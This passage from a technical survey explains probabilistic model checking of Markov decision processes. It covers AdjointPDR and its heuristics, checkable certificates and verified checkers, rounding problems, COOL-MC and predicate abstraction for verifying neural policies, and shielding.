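Each time the state start appears in an inequality, the next step must split that inequality in two, so there would be four inequalities after three steps and eight after five. In a larger model, a single inequality can contain many states with several actions each. If it contains 20 states with two actions each, one backward step can produce 2²⁰ inequalities, or about a million.

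Kori and colleagues avoid this by choosing one action for each state at every backward step, which leaves one inequality. Dropping the others makes the set larger, but the refutation is still correct, because if the larger set is empty, the exact set inside it is empty too. In the paper's four-state example, the exact sets needed two, three and six inequalities in the first three steps.

Not every choice of action leads to a refutation. If the robot always drives slowly, it crashes with probability only 1/48, so the set for λ = 0.11 never becomes empty. AdjointPDR uses its frames to choose actions. It takes a step back only when the recomputed frame violates the current inequality, and it picks actions that preserve the violation. Suppose a frame gives passage 0.244 and done 0. Then "fast" gives start 0.122, which exceeds the limit of 0.11, while "slow" gives only about 0.024, so AdjointPDR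 has to choose "fast".

### The complete search

As in PrIC3, each round adds a frame with the value 1 everywhere. This frame violates the condition that start is at most λ, and AdjointPDR tries to resolve the violation:

1. Recompute the preceding frame with Φ and compare the result with the current inequality.
2. If the result violates it, choose one action per state and take a step back. The new inequality applies to the preceding frame, so return to step 1 from there.
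3. If the result satisfies it, lower the current frame until it satisfies the inequality too. Earlier frames come down with it where they are higher. Drop the inequality and return to the one before it.
4. When no inequalities remain, begin the next round.

The algorithm reports that the model is safe when a frame is nowhere higher than the one before it, and unsafe when a set of lists becomes empty.

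For the robot with λ = 0.11, AdjointPDR reaches the inequality 0.2 · start + 0.7 · done + 0.1 · crash ≤ 0.11 in the third round. The recomputed earliest frame has 1 for crash and 0 elsewhere. The left side is therefore 0.1, so the inequality holds and AdjointPDR lowers its frames. In the fifth round, it completes all the steps in the table and refutes the threshold.

### Why refutations always finish

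On an unsafe model, the number of rounds is limited for the same reason as in PrIC3. Once there are enough frames, the newest one can no longer be lowered to λ.

The number of inequalities that can arise within a given number of backward steps is also finite, because a finite MDP has only finitely many ways to choose one action per state. AdjointPDR never applies the same inequality to the same frame twice, because it only lowers a frame's values, and a frame that satisfies an inequality therefore continues to satisfy it. The search for a refutation must therefore end.

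AdjointPDR may still take a long time, because a refutation needs one inequality for each step back, even in a model where the risk builds up slowly. In the earlier example of a robot that turned back from the passage with probability 0.998, refuting λ = 0.49 required nearly 2,000 paths. AdjointPDR would need about 3,900 backward steps for the same threshold.

AdjointPDR has no similar guarantee for proofs of safety. If it always lowers a frame to exactly the recomputed values, the frames repeat value iteration. For λ = 0.15, every frame then respects the threshold, but the values keep growing, so no two frames ever become equal and the algorithm runs forever on a safe model. Linear programming can always settle the question for a finite MDP, so this nontermination is a weakness of the algorithm.

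### Three ways to lower a frame

To find a proof, AdjointPDR has to leave some room above the recomputed values. Kori and colleagues tested three heuristics for this, all with the same backward steps. For the states in the current inequality, they normally use the limits that the inequality allows, so with λ = 0.15 start gets 0.15. They differ in the values they give to the other states:

- **hCoB** uses the recomputed values.
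- **hCo01** leaves a recomputed value of 0 unchanged and raises every positive value to 1.
- **hCoS** asks the SMT solver Z3 for a piecewise-linear formula in the variables that describe a state, and tries to make the new frame inductive straight away. If Z3 finds no formula, it falls back on hCoB.

With λ = 0.15, hCoB proves the robot safe in three rounds. These are the new frames at the end of each round:

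| Round | Start | Passage | Done | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |

In round 2, passage gets its recomputed value of 0.26. Recomputing this frame gives 0.13 for start, which is below the limit, so the third frame equals the second. Unlike PrIC3, which needed an oracle, hCoB never has to divide the limit between passage and done. hCoB also proves the exact threshold of 0.125 in three rounds, with 0.25 for passage.

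For λ = 0.15, hCo01 takes five rounds. In the second round, it raises passage to 1, which makes the recomputed value of start 0.5. AdjointPDR then has to step back and lower passage to 0.3. Although hCo01's rounding is a disadvantage here, it has an advantage on larger models because values that are always 0 or 1 are more likely to repeat from one frame to the next.

### Results on Markov chains

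Kori and colleagues compared AdjointPDR with LT-PDR, PrIC3 and Storm on nine Markov chains, with 27 thresholds in total and 15 minutes for each. Seven of the thresholds were below the true probability. LT-PDR refuted all seven but proved only four of the 20 true claims, all on grids. AdjointPDR with hCoB also refuted all seven and proved 17 of the true claims. Using hCoS as well raised the number proved to 19.

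The table gives selected times in seconds for the best variant of each algorithm. "Failed" means the algorithm ran out of time or memory.

| Model | States | True probability | λ | AdjointPDR | LT-PDR | PrIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10³ | < 0.001 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 126 | failed |
| Haddad–Monmege | 41 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.004 | failed | 1.2 |
| Haddad–Monmege | 10³ | 0.7 | 0.75 | 60 | failed | failed |
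| Double chain | 10³ | 0.215 | 0.216 | 12 | failed | 172 |
| Double chain | 10³ | 0.215 | 0.15 | 12 | 17 | failed |
| Chain | 10³ | 0.394 | 0.35 | 101 | 435 | 239 |
| Chain | 10³ | 0.394 | 0.4 | 36 | failed | 0.9 |
| Zeroconf | 10⁴ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 | failed | 0.5 |
| Zeroconf | 10⁴ | 0.5 | 0.52 | failed | failed | 0.5 |

AdjointPDR was faster than LT-PDR on almost every task, and usually faster than PrIC3. PrIC3 did better than AdjointPDR where a polynomial or hybrid formula could cover many states at once, as on Zeroconf and the chain with λ = 0.4. Among AdjointPDR's heuristics, only hCoS uses formulas to cover many states, and those formulas can only be piecewise linear. Kori and colleagues believe polynomials would help AdjointPDR too, but they hadn't implemented them.

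On the chain with λ = 0.35, hCo01 was guaranteed to refute the threshold eventually, but it timed out first.

Storm was still much faster overall. On each of the nine models, the faster of its exact engine and its sound value iteration took less than 0.05 seconds. AdjointPDR beat each of these methods on some models. For example, it proved λ = 0.75 for the larger Zeroconf model in 15 seconds, while Storm's exact engine took 262 seconds. Storm's sound value iteration took 0.03 seconds on the same problem.

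### Results when the policy is open

The experiments also include two benchmarks with choices between actions, which are closer to the case of an agent whose policy is unknown. Storm is the only other tool tested on these two, because the PrIC3 prototype didn't run on MDPs.

On CDrive2, which has 38 states, hCo01 took between 0.03 and 0.17 seconds, depending on the threshold. On TireWorld, with 8,670 states, it took between 3.3 and 24.5 seconds. Storm needed about 0.02 seconds for CDrive2 and at most 0.16 for TireWorld.

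The other two heuristics were of little use here. hCoB, the most reliable one on Markov chains, ran out of memory on both models. hCoS solved one of the seven tasks, in 87 seconds. Kori and colleagues conclude that AdjointPDR handles choices well once it has a suitable heuristic. This fits hCo01's results, but two models are little evidence, and a user would have to try several heuristics to find the one that works.

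Kori and colleagues attribute much of Storm's speed to its sparse representation, which stores only the transitions with positive probability. A full table for TireWorld would have about 75 million entries for each action, nearly all of them 0. The two Haddad–Monmege chains support this explanation. When the number of states rose from 41 to about 1,000, AdjointPDR's time rose from 0.004 to 60 seconds, while the time for Storm's exact engine rose from 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. AdjointPDR also calculates with exact fractions, which is slow, but this can't account for the gap because Storm's exact engine does the same.

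The implementation was a Haskell prototype, with about 100 lines for the general algorithm and 240 for the heuristics. A sparse version could be much faster, though it would still need the same rounds and backward steps.

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) presents IC3Syn, which combines IC3's frames and backward search with language models. IC3Syn works on transition systems without probabilities.

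## Certificates that let a third party check a verdict

Most model checkers return only a probability or a verdict, and the user has to trust the program. A certificate is data that a simple, independent program can use to confirm the verdict without repeating the search, so the user no longer has to trust the model checker. When PrIC3 or AdjointPDR proves a model safe, it produces an inductive bound that anyone can check as a certificate.

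### How a model checker can be wrong

Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error: programming bugs, algorithms or shortcuts that their designers didn't realize were unsound, rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial linear programming solvers.

Several such errors have been documented. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, describe an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration. The omission causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it. They also report that mcsta's version of interval iteration for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. Rounding can even reverse a verdict when the true probability is very close to λ.

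Kohlen and colleagues proved the program itself correct. They first proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that interval iteration works. They then turned the algorithm into low-level code in small steps, proving at each step that the code still does what the algorithm requires. The resulting code runs inside mcsta and is competitive in speed with unverified tools.

A proof of this kind covers one algorithm, and the rest of mcsta still contains unverified parts. With certificates, the program that searches for the answer can be complicated and unreliable, because only the much simpler checker has to be correct.

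### Witnessing subsystems

A witnessing subsystem is a part of the model that is enough to establish the verdict, like those PrIC3's outer loop uses for refutations. It also shows a designer where the risk comes from.

A weakness of using a subsystem as a certificate is that the recipient still has to compute the maximal probability of reaching a bad state inside it. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) points out that this is as hard as checking the original model. The recipient gains something only if the subsystem is much smaller, and even then has to trust another model checker.

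Subsystems can also prove safety if every policy eventually reaches a bad state or a state from which no bad state can be reached. A risk of at most λ then means that every policy ends safely with probability at least 1 − λ. To prove this, one keeps some of the states and counts every transition that leaves them as a crash. For λ = 0.5, it is enough to keep start and done, because both "fast" and "slow" lead directly to done with probability at least 0.5. For λ = 0.15, the subsystem must also include passage.

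### Farkas certificates

Farkas certificates are much easier to check. Funke and colleagues derived them from Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities. Roughly, either a system of inequalities has a solution, or adding them up with suitable weights gives a contradiction.

For the threshold question, the inequalities define an inductive bound and require the initial state's value to be at most λ. A solution proves that the model is safe. If there is no solution, the weights prove that it is unsafe.

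For the robot, every inductive bound has to satisfy these two inequalities:

- start ≥ 0.5 · passage
- passage ≥ 0.4 · start + 0.2

The certificate consists of two numbers, 1.2 and 0.6. Multiplying the first inequality by 1.2 and the second by 0.6, then adding the results, cancels passage and leaves 0.96 · start ≥ 0.12. Every inductive bound therefore gives start a value of at least 0.125. The true probabilities are themselves an inductive bound, so the true probability at start is also at least 0.125, and the model is unsafe for λ = 0.11.

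These weights also have a meaning of their own. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, interpret them as the expected number of times that a policy takes each action. The checker makes sure that the robot leaves no state more often than it enters it:

- The robot begins in start once and returns 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 times, so it can leave 1.2 times.
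- It enters passage 0.5 · 1.2 = 0.6 times, so it can leave 0.6 times.
- It crashes 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 times, which is more than 0.11.

Funke and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state. The "wait" action violates this assumption, so the user would first have to collapse the end components, and the certificate would then apply only to the collapsed model. Refutations do not need such a strong assumption. Baier and colleagues state the same condition on the visit counts for models in which every state can reach a final state, even if some policies never do, and the robot with "wait" is such a model.

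### From a certificate to a small subsystem

Funke and colleagues also prove that the states with positive weights in a refutation always form a witnessing subsystem, and the weights show which actions to take there. In the example, these states are start, where the action is "fast", and passage. The certificate with the most zero weights gives the smallest subsystem.

The problem of finding that certificate is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops, so Funke and colleagues use a heuristic. It solves a linear program that minimises the sum of the weights, then solves it again with a heavy penalty on the weights that were small the first time, which pushes many of them to zero.

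They tested the heuristic on several models, including a version of the BRP protocol with 15,875 states. The heuristic's running time did not depend on λ, and it never used more than 200 MB of memory. COMICS, an earlier tool that builds a subsystem path by path, took longer as λ rose, and one of its two modes exceeded the 100 GB memory limit on the BRP model. The exact search for a smallest subsystem reached the 30-minute limit on almost all the Markov chains.

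To validate their program, Funke and colleagues used PRISM to recompute the probability in each subsystem. PRISM's result deviated in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and by less than 10⁻⁸, which they attribute to rounding. A deviation this small can still make a correct witness appear to miss the threshold.

### Why a lower bound needs a ranking

The fixed point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues work for every finite MDP, with or without end components. They use only an inductive bound to certify an upper bound.

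A refutation needs a lower bound that exceeds λ. Reversing the condition, so that the Bellman operator Φ must not lower the values, does not guarantee a lower bound. The true probabilities are the least fixed point of Φ, so values that Φ does not raise always lie at or above them. The reversed condition only guarantees that the values lie at or below the greatest fixed point, which can be far too high. For the robot, assigning the value 1 to every state meets the reversed condition because these values are also a fixed point of Φ.

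Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a ranking, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Bad states have rank 0. A certificate for a lower bound has to meet three conditions:

1. Φ lowers no value.
2. Every other state with a finite rank has an action that keeps up its value and can lead to a state of lower rank. An action keeps up the value if the average over its successors is at least as high.
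3. Every state with a positive value has a finite rank.

The following certificate refutes λ = 0.11 for the robot:

| State | Value | Recomputed value | Rank | Step to a lower rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.12 | 0.1225 | 2 | "fast" to passage |
| passage | 0.245 | 0.248 | 1 | to crash |
| done | 0 | 0 | ∞ | not needed |
| crash | 1 | 1 | 0 | not needed |

To see why this works, suppose the robot always takes an action that satisfies the second condition. The expected value of its state then never falls below the initial 0.12. The robot also can't stay forever in states with positive values, since from each of them it has some chance of going down the ranks to a crash. It therefore ends up either in crash, which has value 1, or among states with value 0. In the long run, the expected value equals the probability of a crash, so that probability is at least 0.12.

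The certificate doesn't have to list the policy, because the checker can work out suitable actions from the values and ranks. Chatterjee and colleagues also describe a version that includes the policy.

### A false certificate

The ranking matters more when the robot can wait at start. Suppose someone claims that the crash probability is at least 0.9 from start and 0.56 from passage. Both numbers are far too high, but they pass the value test because waiting keeps the value of start at 0.9, and the recomputed value of passage is 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.56.

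The ranking test exposes the error. The average is 0.28 for "fast" and 0.056 for "slow", so only "wait" maintains the value of 0.9. But "wait" leads back to start, which cannot have a lower rank than itself. Start would therefore need an infinite rank, which the third condition forbids because start's value is positive.

The correct certificate with 0.12 and 0.245 still passes because "fast" is available. Larger end components cause the same problem as "wait", and the same test catches it. If a robot drives back and forth between two rooms, it can maintain any value assigned to both, but each room would need a lower rank than the other, which is impossible.

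The three kinds of evidence differ mainly in the work they leave to the recipient:

| Evidence | For a proof of safety | For a refutation | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessing subsystem | part of the model that ends safely often enough | part of the model that is already unsafe | solve the smaller model |
| Farkas certificate | one value per state | one weight per state and action | check one inequality per action or state |
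| Fixed point certificate | one value per state | one value and one rank per state | recompute each state once |

Farkas and fixed point certificates are nearly the same for proofs of safety but differ more for refutations. The visit counts in a Farkas refutation describe how the process behaves from the initial state, whereas a fixed point certificate bounds the risk from every state.

### How rounding breaks a certificate

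A certificate checker has to calculate with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. Most model checkers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the values they compute often fail an exact check even when those values are true bounds.

If a computer rounds every value to two decimals, value iteration from below gives the robot the value 0.12 at start and 0.24 at passage after four rounds. In the fifth round, the value at passage becomes 0.248, which the computer rounds to 0.25. Both 0.12 and 0.25 are true lower bounds, since the exact probabilities are 0.125 and 0.25. But the checker recomputes the value at passage exactly and gets 0.248, which is lower than the listed 0.25, so it has to reject the list.

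Directed rounding fixes this example. The program always rounds down when it approaches the probability from below and up when it approaches from above. Passage then stays at 0.24, and the list passes. However, the values may stop improving too early. With two decimals, the robot's lower bound would stay at 0.12, so the program could never refute λ = 0.121.

Smoothing tackles the problem differently, by moving each value only part of the way towards its recomputed value:

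new value = γ · old value + (1 − γ) · recomputed value,

where γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If start has the value 0.1 and the recomputed value is 0.12, then γ = 0.05 gives 0.119. The exact recomputed value in the next round is at least 0.12, so a small rounding error no longer matters. Plain value iteration often leaves no such room. In the robot example, the value of start changes only in every second round, and in the rounds between it equals its recomputed value exactly. Smoothing doesn't change the least fixed point, but a high γ makes the iteration slower.

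### The measured results

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested several ways of computing them. The certified lower and upper bounds for every state had to have a relative difference of at most one millionth. Bounds this tight show whether the true probability is above a threshold, unless the two are extremely close.

One method was exact policy iteration, which starts with some policy, solves its equations in exact fractions, and switches to better actions until no switch helps. The others were versions of interval iteration with floating-point numbers. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes. The benchmarks included expected rewards as well as reachability probabilities, because the certificates cover both.

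| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| With directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| With smoothing, γ = 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| With both, γ = 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |
| With both, γ = 0.8 | 342 | 38 | 67 |

Chatterjee and colleagues list 366 benchmark instances from a standard collection and 71 others, which makes 437, but each row of results adds up to 447. The published conference version of their paper has the same discrepancy and doesn't explain it.

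An answer can be correct even if its certificate is invalid, as the two-decimal example shows. Still, ordinary interval iteration failed to produce a valid certificate for half of the instances. Directed rounding alone fixed only about a third of these failures. One likely reason is that Storm first converts the transition probabilities to the nearest floating-point numbers. A probability of 0.1, for example, has no exact binary form, so the iteration runs on a slightly different model from the one the checker uses.

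Smoothing helped more. Chatterjee and colleagues found that interval iteration worked best overall with directed rounding and smoothing at γ = 0.05, although γ = 0.8 gave four more valid certificates. Exact policy iteration solved many instances that this version could not, and vice versa. Together, the two methods certified 396 of the 447 instances.

Producing certificates usually at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration and multiplied that of interval iteration with both repairs by about 1.5 to 4. Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 10⁵ states, but it usually timed out for models with more than 10⁷.

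These certificates list every state, so they don't suit the huge models on which PrIC3 did best. Checking PrIC3's formulas for such models would require an SMT solver, which is itself complicated outside software. Chatterjee and colleagues hope to extend their certificates to methods that describe states symbolically or explore only part of the model.

### The verified checker

Storm can check its own certificates, and during development these checks helped find bugs in the new code. For stronger assurance, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote a separate checker in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that it accepts only correct bounds, then had Isabelle generate a program from the verified definitions. The program calculates in exact fractions. They published the checker and all its proofs in an *Artifact* (2025), so others can inspect and rerun them.

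The checker took a few seconds on models with up to about 10⁵ states, and usually less than 30 seconds on those with up to 10⁶. It spent much of this time reading the files. Adding this check to exact policy iteration with certificates roughly doubled the running time, and some additional instances ran out of time or memory.

### What stays unverified

The checker starts from a list of states and transitions, but people usually describe a model in a higher-level language such as PRISM's. Storm translates this description into the list. No proof covers the translation or the code that writes the model and certificate to files and reads them back.

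An error at this stage can invalidate the verdict without the checker detecting it. Suppose the translation changed the robot's probability of crashing in the passage from 0.2 to 0.02 and added the difference to done. The maximal crash probability would then be 0.0125 instead of 0.125. Storm could produce a valid certificate for λ = 0.02, and the verified checker would correctly accept it for the model in the file. To catch such an error, a third party could translate the original description with a different program and check the certificate against the result.

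The checker doesn't test whether the model fits the agent. It takes the transition probabilities as given, whether an engineer derived them from the design or estimated them from 50 trips. It also can't detect a missing action or a state description that omits whether the floor is wet. For a learning agent, such mismatches are probably a more serious risk than a rounding error in the sixth decimal.

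### Certificates for several objectives

Designers often want more than one guarantee. For example, they may want a server to answer every request with probability above 0.9 and to fail with probability below 0.01. A policy that satisfies one of these goals may violate the other. Baier and colleagues developed certificates for such combinations. The certificates also cover properties of endless behaviour, such as returning to a charger again and again.

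The visit counts of a Farkas certificate can also show that one policy meets several goals. When each goal is to reach a set of states, one list of counts describes the policy, and the checker adds up a separate total for each goal. To prove that no policy can meet all the goals, the certificate instead contains weights that combine the goals into one.

Endless behaviour happens inside end components, so the model checker must find them and collapse the maximal ones. Baier and colleagues certify this step too. They give each state in a component two numbers. One decreases along a route from that state to a chosen central state, and the other increases along a route from the central state back to it. Together, the numbers show that the process can get from any state in the component to any other. A ranking they adapted from the fixed point certificates then shows that no end components remain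 after the collapse.

The size of the certificates grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the number of objectives. The exponential growth may be unavoidable, because deciding whether some end component satisfies several of these infinite-horizon properties at once is NP-complete.

Baier and colleagues implemented the method on top of Storm and limited each run to ten minutes. For about 88% of 167 models, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. The exceptions had more than 15 million states or very many components, and for some of them the time nearly doubled or the run reached the ten-minute limit. Certifying complete queries often took at most twice as long as answering them, but a few cases took much longer.

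They also compared their tool with the fixed point version of Storm on 72 problems with one reachability objective. Both tools used exact policy iteration and produced only valid certificates. The fixed point certificates took less time because they needed only one run of policy iteration, while their tool also had to compute the visit counts. For a single threshold such as λ, fixed point certificates are therefore faster to produce, and they already have a verified checker.

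## Checking a trained neural policy against a threshold

Once training is over, it is enough to check whether the trained policy reaches a bad state with probability above λ. The policy is usually a neural network that scores each action given a description of the state, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is easier to check than the full MDP. But the network's choices are not listed in a table, so a checker has to run the network in every state the agent can reach or analyze many states at once.

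### Running the network state by state

COOL-MC, a tool that connects reinforcement learning with Storm, runs the network. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, describes the procedure:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and see which action it picks.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability. Ignore the other actions.
4. Do the same for each new state until none are left. Don't go beyond states that already settle the question, such as bad states.
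5. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm, which computes the probability of reaching a bad state.

For a network that always drives the robot slowly, the chain has no transition for "fast", and Storm returns the same crash probability as before, 1/48. This calculation covers every run the policy can produce, whereas simulation estimates the probability from sampled runs.

COOL-MC uses only the network's output, so the network's internal structure doesn't matter, but the states and actions must be discrete and the policy must be memoryless. If the network picks an action that isn't available, the program takes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to a deployed agent only if the agent follows the same rule.

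### Three bridges over twenty years

Gross used COOL-MC to check a policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge's condition is rated from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and all three start at 7 or better. Every year, the agent decides for each bridge whether to do nothing (cost 0), carry out minor maintenance (1) or major maintenance (2), or replace it (4). The budget resets to 10 every four years. A bridge left alone drops by at most one level a year, and is more likely to drop if its condition is worse.

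A network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons learned a policy from 10,000 simulated episodes. COOL-MC then built a separate chain for each of four events:

| Event | Probability | States | Transitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51.1 s |
| A bridge becomes critical (2 or below) | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 100,444 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge becomes poor | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 31,494 | 6.5 s |
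| The budget runs out | 0.0000012 | 27,033 | 216,187 | 56.6 s |

The policy passes a threshold of 0.05 for bridge failure but would not pass one of 0.03. Every run ends within 20 years, so the slow convergence that can make value iteration's results inaccurate doesn't occur here.

The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain for bridge failure has 18% of the states but less than 0.5% of the transitions, because the network picks only one of up to 63 joint actions in each state. The chain for poor condition is the smallest because COOL-MC stops wherever a bridge becomes poor.

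This MDP was still small enough for Storm to check in full, and Gross found that the lowest achievable probability is 0 for all four events. The budget is therefore large enough to prevent every failure, so the remaining 3.55% is due to what the network learned.

COOL-MC can also change the network's inputs and repeat the check. When Gross rounded the condition of the first bridge to three levels, the failure probability hardly changed. When the input always indicated the last four years, the probability rose to 0.075. This suggests that the policy does too little maintenance towards the end, when failures after year 20 no longer reduce its reward. The safety property also ends at year 20, so it doesn't count those failures either.

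Gross constructed many of the deterioration rates artificially, so the figures are weak evidence about real bridges. They do show that a check of this size takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

Larger models are harder to check. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checked agents trained to fight Pokémon battles. For a late stage of a battle, the chain had 6,720 states and the check took 401 seconds, while the full model ran out of memory with 31.5 million states. For a whole battle, COOL-MC also failed, reaching the 24-hour time limit. By contrast, the MDP in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) is small enough for PRISM or Storm to check directly.

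### Policies written by language models

A policy network can also be made without training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small networks directly as numbers. Each language model receives the PRISM description of the MDP, the property to satisfy and the shape of the network. COOL-MC checks the resulting network, and if it misses the threshold, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, then edits the weights.

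The tasks were crossing a slippery grid with four holes, driving a taxi that has to refuel, and trading in a simple stock market. Gross compared each network with the best probability that any policy could achieve, which is 0.822 for the grid and 1 for the other two. All 18 networks achieved the best probability before receiving any feedback from COOL-MC. The problems were small, with at most 14,551 states, and the networks had two layers of 32 neurons.

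The study also shows that a simpler test, measuring how often a network chooses an optimal action, can be misleading. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but completed both of their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

Gross also added a safety requirement that, until the taxi had finished both jobs, it must never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the network's weights to make it agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. COOL-MC detected the error, and one more edit fixed it.

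A verdict also depends on the model used in the check. Gross took the six taxi networks that had completed two jobs and checked them on a version of the model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The original check couldn't have revealed this difference because it stopped after the second job.

### Grouping states with predicates

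COOL-MC has to visit every state that the policy can reach. This is impossible if there are too many, or if the agent may start from any of a huge number of states. Policy predicate abstraction instead treats many states as one. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended it to models with probabilities.

A predicate is a condition on the variables that describe a state, such as "the battery charge is below 50". States that satisfy the same predicates form a group. A group has a transition if at least one of its states has that transition under the action the network picks in that state. An SMT solver checks whether such a state exists. These queries take a lot of computation because the formula contains the whole network, with a nonlinear constraint for every hidden neuron.

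A group can therefore have several transitions even though the network makes only one choice in each state. The method assumes the worst of them, which can only overestimate the risk. The search works as follows:

1. Begin with a single predicate that separates bad states from the rest.
2. Compute the maximal probability of reaching a bad group. If it is at most λ, the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, take the start group and the transitions that give this maximum. They form an abstract counterexample. List its paths to a bad group, most probable first, until their total exceeds λ.
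4. Check whether the network can really produce these paths. If it can, the policy is unsafe.
5. If it can't, add predicates that rule out the error, and go back to step 2.

This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Hermanns and colleagues had adapted to probabilistic systems in 2008. Vinzent and colleagues added the neural policy.

Suppose the network always drives the robot fast and λ is 0.15. The abstraction starts with two groups of states, crashed and not crashed. The not-crashed group includes the passage, so the abstraction allows a crash on the first move with probability 0.2. That exceeds 0.15, but the robot begins at start, where its first move can't cause a crash. The counterexample is therefore false, so the method adds a predicate for being in the passage.

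Start and done still share a group, so the abstraction lets the robot set off again after it has finished. One more predicate separates them, and the maximum is then 0.125, which proves the policy safe. In a real model, each of the four groups might contain thousands of states that differ in battery charge, time of day or other details that don't affect the risk.

### Two sources of false counterexamples

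The error in the robot example is that a single path is impossible. A path can be impossible because of the environment, as it was there, or because of the network. For example, the path may need the agent to turn left in some group of states. The network does turn left in some of those states, but it turns right in the ones the agent can reach. The method then looks for a predicate that separates the states where the network turns left from the reachable states where it turns right.

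The other source of error arises only in probabilistic models. Each path is possible, but not from the same start state. Suppose the robot's first move takes it into a left or a right room, with probability 0.5 each. In the left room, the network steers the robot onto a dangerous shortcut if the battery charge is below 50. In the right room, it does so if the charge is 50 or more. Each shortcut ends in a crash with probability 0.2, and the charge doesn't change on the way.

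If the abstraction leaves out the robot's charge, it contains two paths to a bad state, each with probability 0.1. Their total of 0.2 exceeds the threshold λ = 0.15. But the robot starts with one particular charge, which allows only one of them, so the true risk is 0.1. The method needs a predicate that divides the start states by charge.

Vinzent and colleagues check the environment first, because queries that include the network take more computation. Their final test examines only one set of paths and can reject a real counterexample. Such a rejection adds extra rounds but can't cause a wrong verdict. The model has finitely many states, so in the worst case the groups shrink until the abstraction is exact.

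### How far the abstraction gets

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a task and a trained network. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Instead of checking one threshold, the program changed λ in steps of 0.05 and narrowed the range for the true probability. The bad events were too many blocks on a table, a puzzle tile in a forbidden position and a package dropped from a truck. These are some of the results:

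| Task | Neurons per layer | Range for the probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Sliding puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | ran out |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | ran out |

The program finished on 16 of the 32 combinations. In ten of these, the policy had a probability of at least 0.95 of reaching a bad state. In the other six, the upper bound on that probability was between 0.19 and 0.41. So none of the experiments proved that the probability was below 0.1. This may be because the policies were unsafe, but on the puzzle and transport tasks the method usually couldn't determine whether they were.

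Part of the difficulty is the number of paths a single counterexample can require, which exceeded 10,000 on eight combinations. Other refutations that list paths one by one have the same weakness.

As with other methods, a looser threshold takes less time to prove. For one network whose true probability lies between 0.27 and 0.28, proving λ = 0.3 took 805 seconds and proving λ = 0.5 took 399 seconds.

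Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including Storm, PRISM and PET. Storm solved one task in 180 seconds, where the new method needed less than 80. All other attempts with the five checkers ran out of time or memory. The five did not include COOL-MC, which runs the network instead of translating it. A comparison would have been useful even though listing all the states was infeasible on these tasks, because COOL-MC lists only the states that the policy reaches.

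### Shielding an agent that is still learning

Any change to a network's weights can invalidate the result of an earlier check. In the taxi example, an edit that seemed to improve the network lowered its probability of success from 1 to 0. Checking a learner after every update would be slow, and an agent that learns in the real world could crash before anyone had checked it.

Shielding instead places a program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment to block actions whose risk is too high, regardless of the policy's current weights. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that keeps the probability of reaching a bad state at or below λ in every training run.

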